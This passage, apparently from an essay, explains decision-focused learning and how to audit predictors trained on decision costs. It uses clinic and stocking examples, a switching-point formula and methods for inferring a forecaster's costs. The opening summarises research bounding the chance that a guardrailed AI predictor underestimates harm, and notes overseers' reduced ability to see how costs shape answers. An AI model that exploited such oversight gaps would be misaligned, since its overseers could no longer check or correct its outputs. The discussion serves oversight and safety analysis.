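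The 2026 paper argues that the restriction makes a dangerous predictor unlikely. To cause a serious disaster from behind a guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many questions. The central theorem limits the probability of getting such a predictor to

(largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss) × (largest factor by which training raises that share)

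If the share is at most one in a million and training raises it at most a hundredfold, the probability is at most one in ten thousand. These figures are illustrative, and the theorem supplies neither. Bengio and colleagues argue that the increase from training should be small because training contains no signal about consequences. That reason would no longer hold if the loss were based on consequences.

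Bengio and colleagues describe requirements for the system rather than a finished algorithm, and they acknowledge that one of these requirements is difficult to test from a predictor's behaviour alone. Their safety argument doesn't cover errors caused by too little data, or deliberate misuse. They also leave people to define harm, which they call a very difficult normative question.

The danger described in the 2025 paper is remote from a stock forecast for a warehouse, and the paper allows that narrow systems with goals might be safe if their abilities are sufficiently limited. But its recommendation also makes sense for keeping ordinary control over values as predictors improve. Decision-focused learning helps most when a model is too simple to fit the truth, so it should usually help a very capable predictor less. It also poses a greater risk to the people overseeing such a predictor,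 because they are less able to notice how the costs have changed its answers.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to publish the training costs, along with the constraints, the outcome the model predicts and the name of whoever approved them. People can then see what they might want to contest, but not how the costs affected a particular prediction. Few patients could work that out from a cost ratio and a description of the training method.

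Keeping an accuracy-trained model for comparison can reveal some of the effects of building costs into the predictor. In the three-group clinic, the comparison would cast doubt on the decision-trained line's figure for the sickest group. Staff with limited time could review only the cases where the two models lead to different decisions. In those cases the accuracy-trained model may be the one that is wrong, as the clinic's least-squares line was for the middle group at a cost ratio of 4. Both models may also be wrong where they agree, if they were trained on the same faulty records.

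A hospital can also show how the best decision depends on the cost ratio. For a patient with risk p, treatment becomes the better choice when the ratio is above

(1 − p)/p

At a risk of 15%, the switching point is about 5.7, so the two men considering a biopsy can see that they are on opposite sides of it. At a risk of 60%, it is about 0.7, so anyone who considers a missed case at least as bad as an unneeded treatment should choose treatment. This kind of display can help people avoid arguing about values that don't affect the decision. But it needs accurate probabilities. For the clinic's sickest group, the decision-trained figure of 25% gives a switching point of 3, whereas the true risk of 80% gives 0.25.

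If nobody published the costs, an auditor might try to infer them from past forecasts. The economists Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann proposed a method for this in 2005. According to *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (2020), the method treats the costs as unknown and searches for the values that would make the forecasts most rational.

Suppose the error e is the outcome minus the forecast. One simple loss, given in *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* (2025), is

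τe if the forecast was too low, and (1 − τ)|e| if it was too high

where τ is a number between 0 and 1. Someone who minimises this loss will choose a forecast that the outcome falls below in a share τ of cases. If demand was below a shop's forecast on 80 days out of 100, the auditor can infer that τ is about 0.8, which means that the shop considered forecasting too little four times as costly as forecasting too much. These are the costs in the original stocking example, where a missed sale lost a profit of 8 and an unsold unit wasted 2.

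The answer depends heavily on the assumed form of the loss. Suppose demand fell short of the forecast by an average of 5 units on those 80 days, and exceeded it by an average of 40 on the other 20. If the shop's loss grew with the square of the error instead, the same records would imply that τ is

(0.8 × 5)/(0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40) = 1/3

The auditor would now conclude that the shop weighted underforecasts only half as heavily as overforecasts.

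The method also assumes that the forecaster used the available information well and that the costs stayed the same. Otherwise, a pattern caused by poor data or an outdated model could look like a preference. According to *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (2023), the 2005 method includes a test of rationality. If the assumptions hold, one value of τ should explain the errors in different circumstances. If the shop's forecasts imply 0.8 on weekdays and 0.4 at weekends, and the difference is too large to be chance, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. The auditor can't tell from the test whether the forecaster made mistakes, had different costs at weekends or used another form of loss.

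Sometimes the records fit several aims equally well. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) examined forecasts of the dollar-euro exchange rate that repeated the latest rate. It could not reject the hypothesis that they were rational forecasts of the mean, the median, the most likely value or any mixture of these.

Decision-trained predictors are also hard to audit because their training loss depends on the decision, not directly on the size of the error. The clinic's line with risks of 5%, 15% and 25% leads to the best decision for every group at any cost ratio between 3 and 9, and also at any ratio above 19. An auditor who knew the true risks perfectly could rule out some ratios but not discover that the engineers had used 4. Cost-weighted scores are easier to audit if the model is flexible and has enough data, since comparing their odds with the true odds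 reveals the weight. For a predictor trained on pure decision loss, the clinic would have to keep the training record to show which ratio was used.
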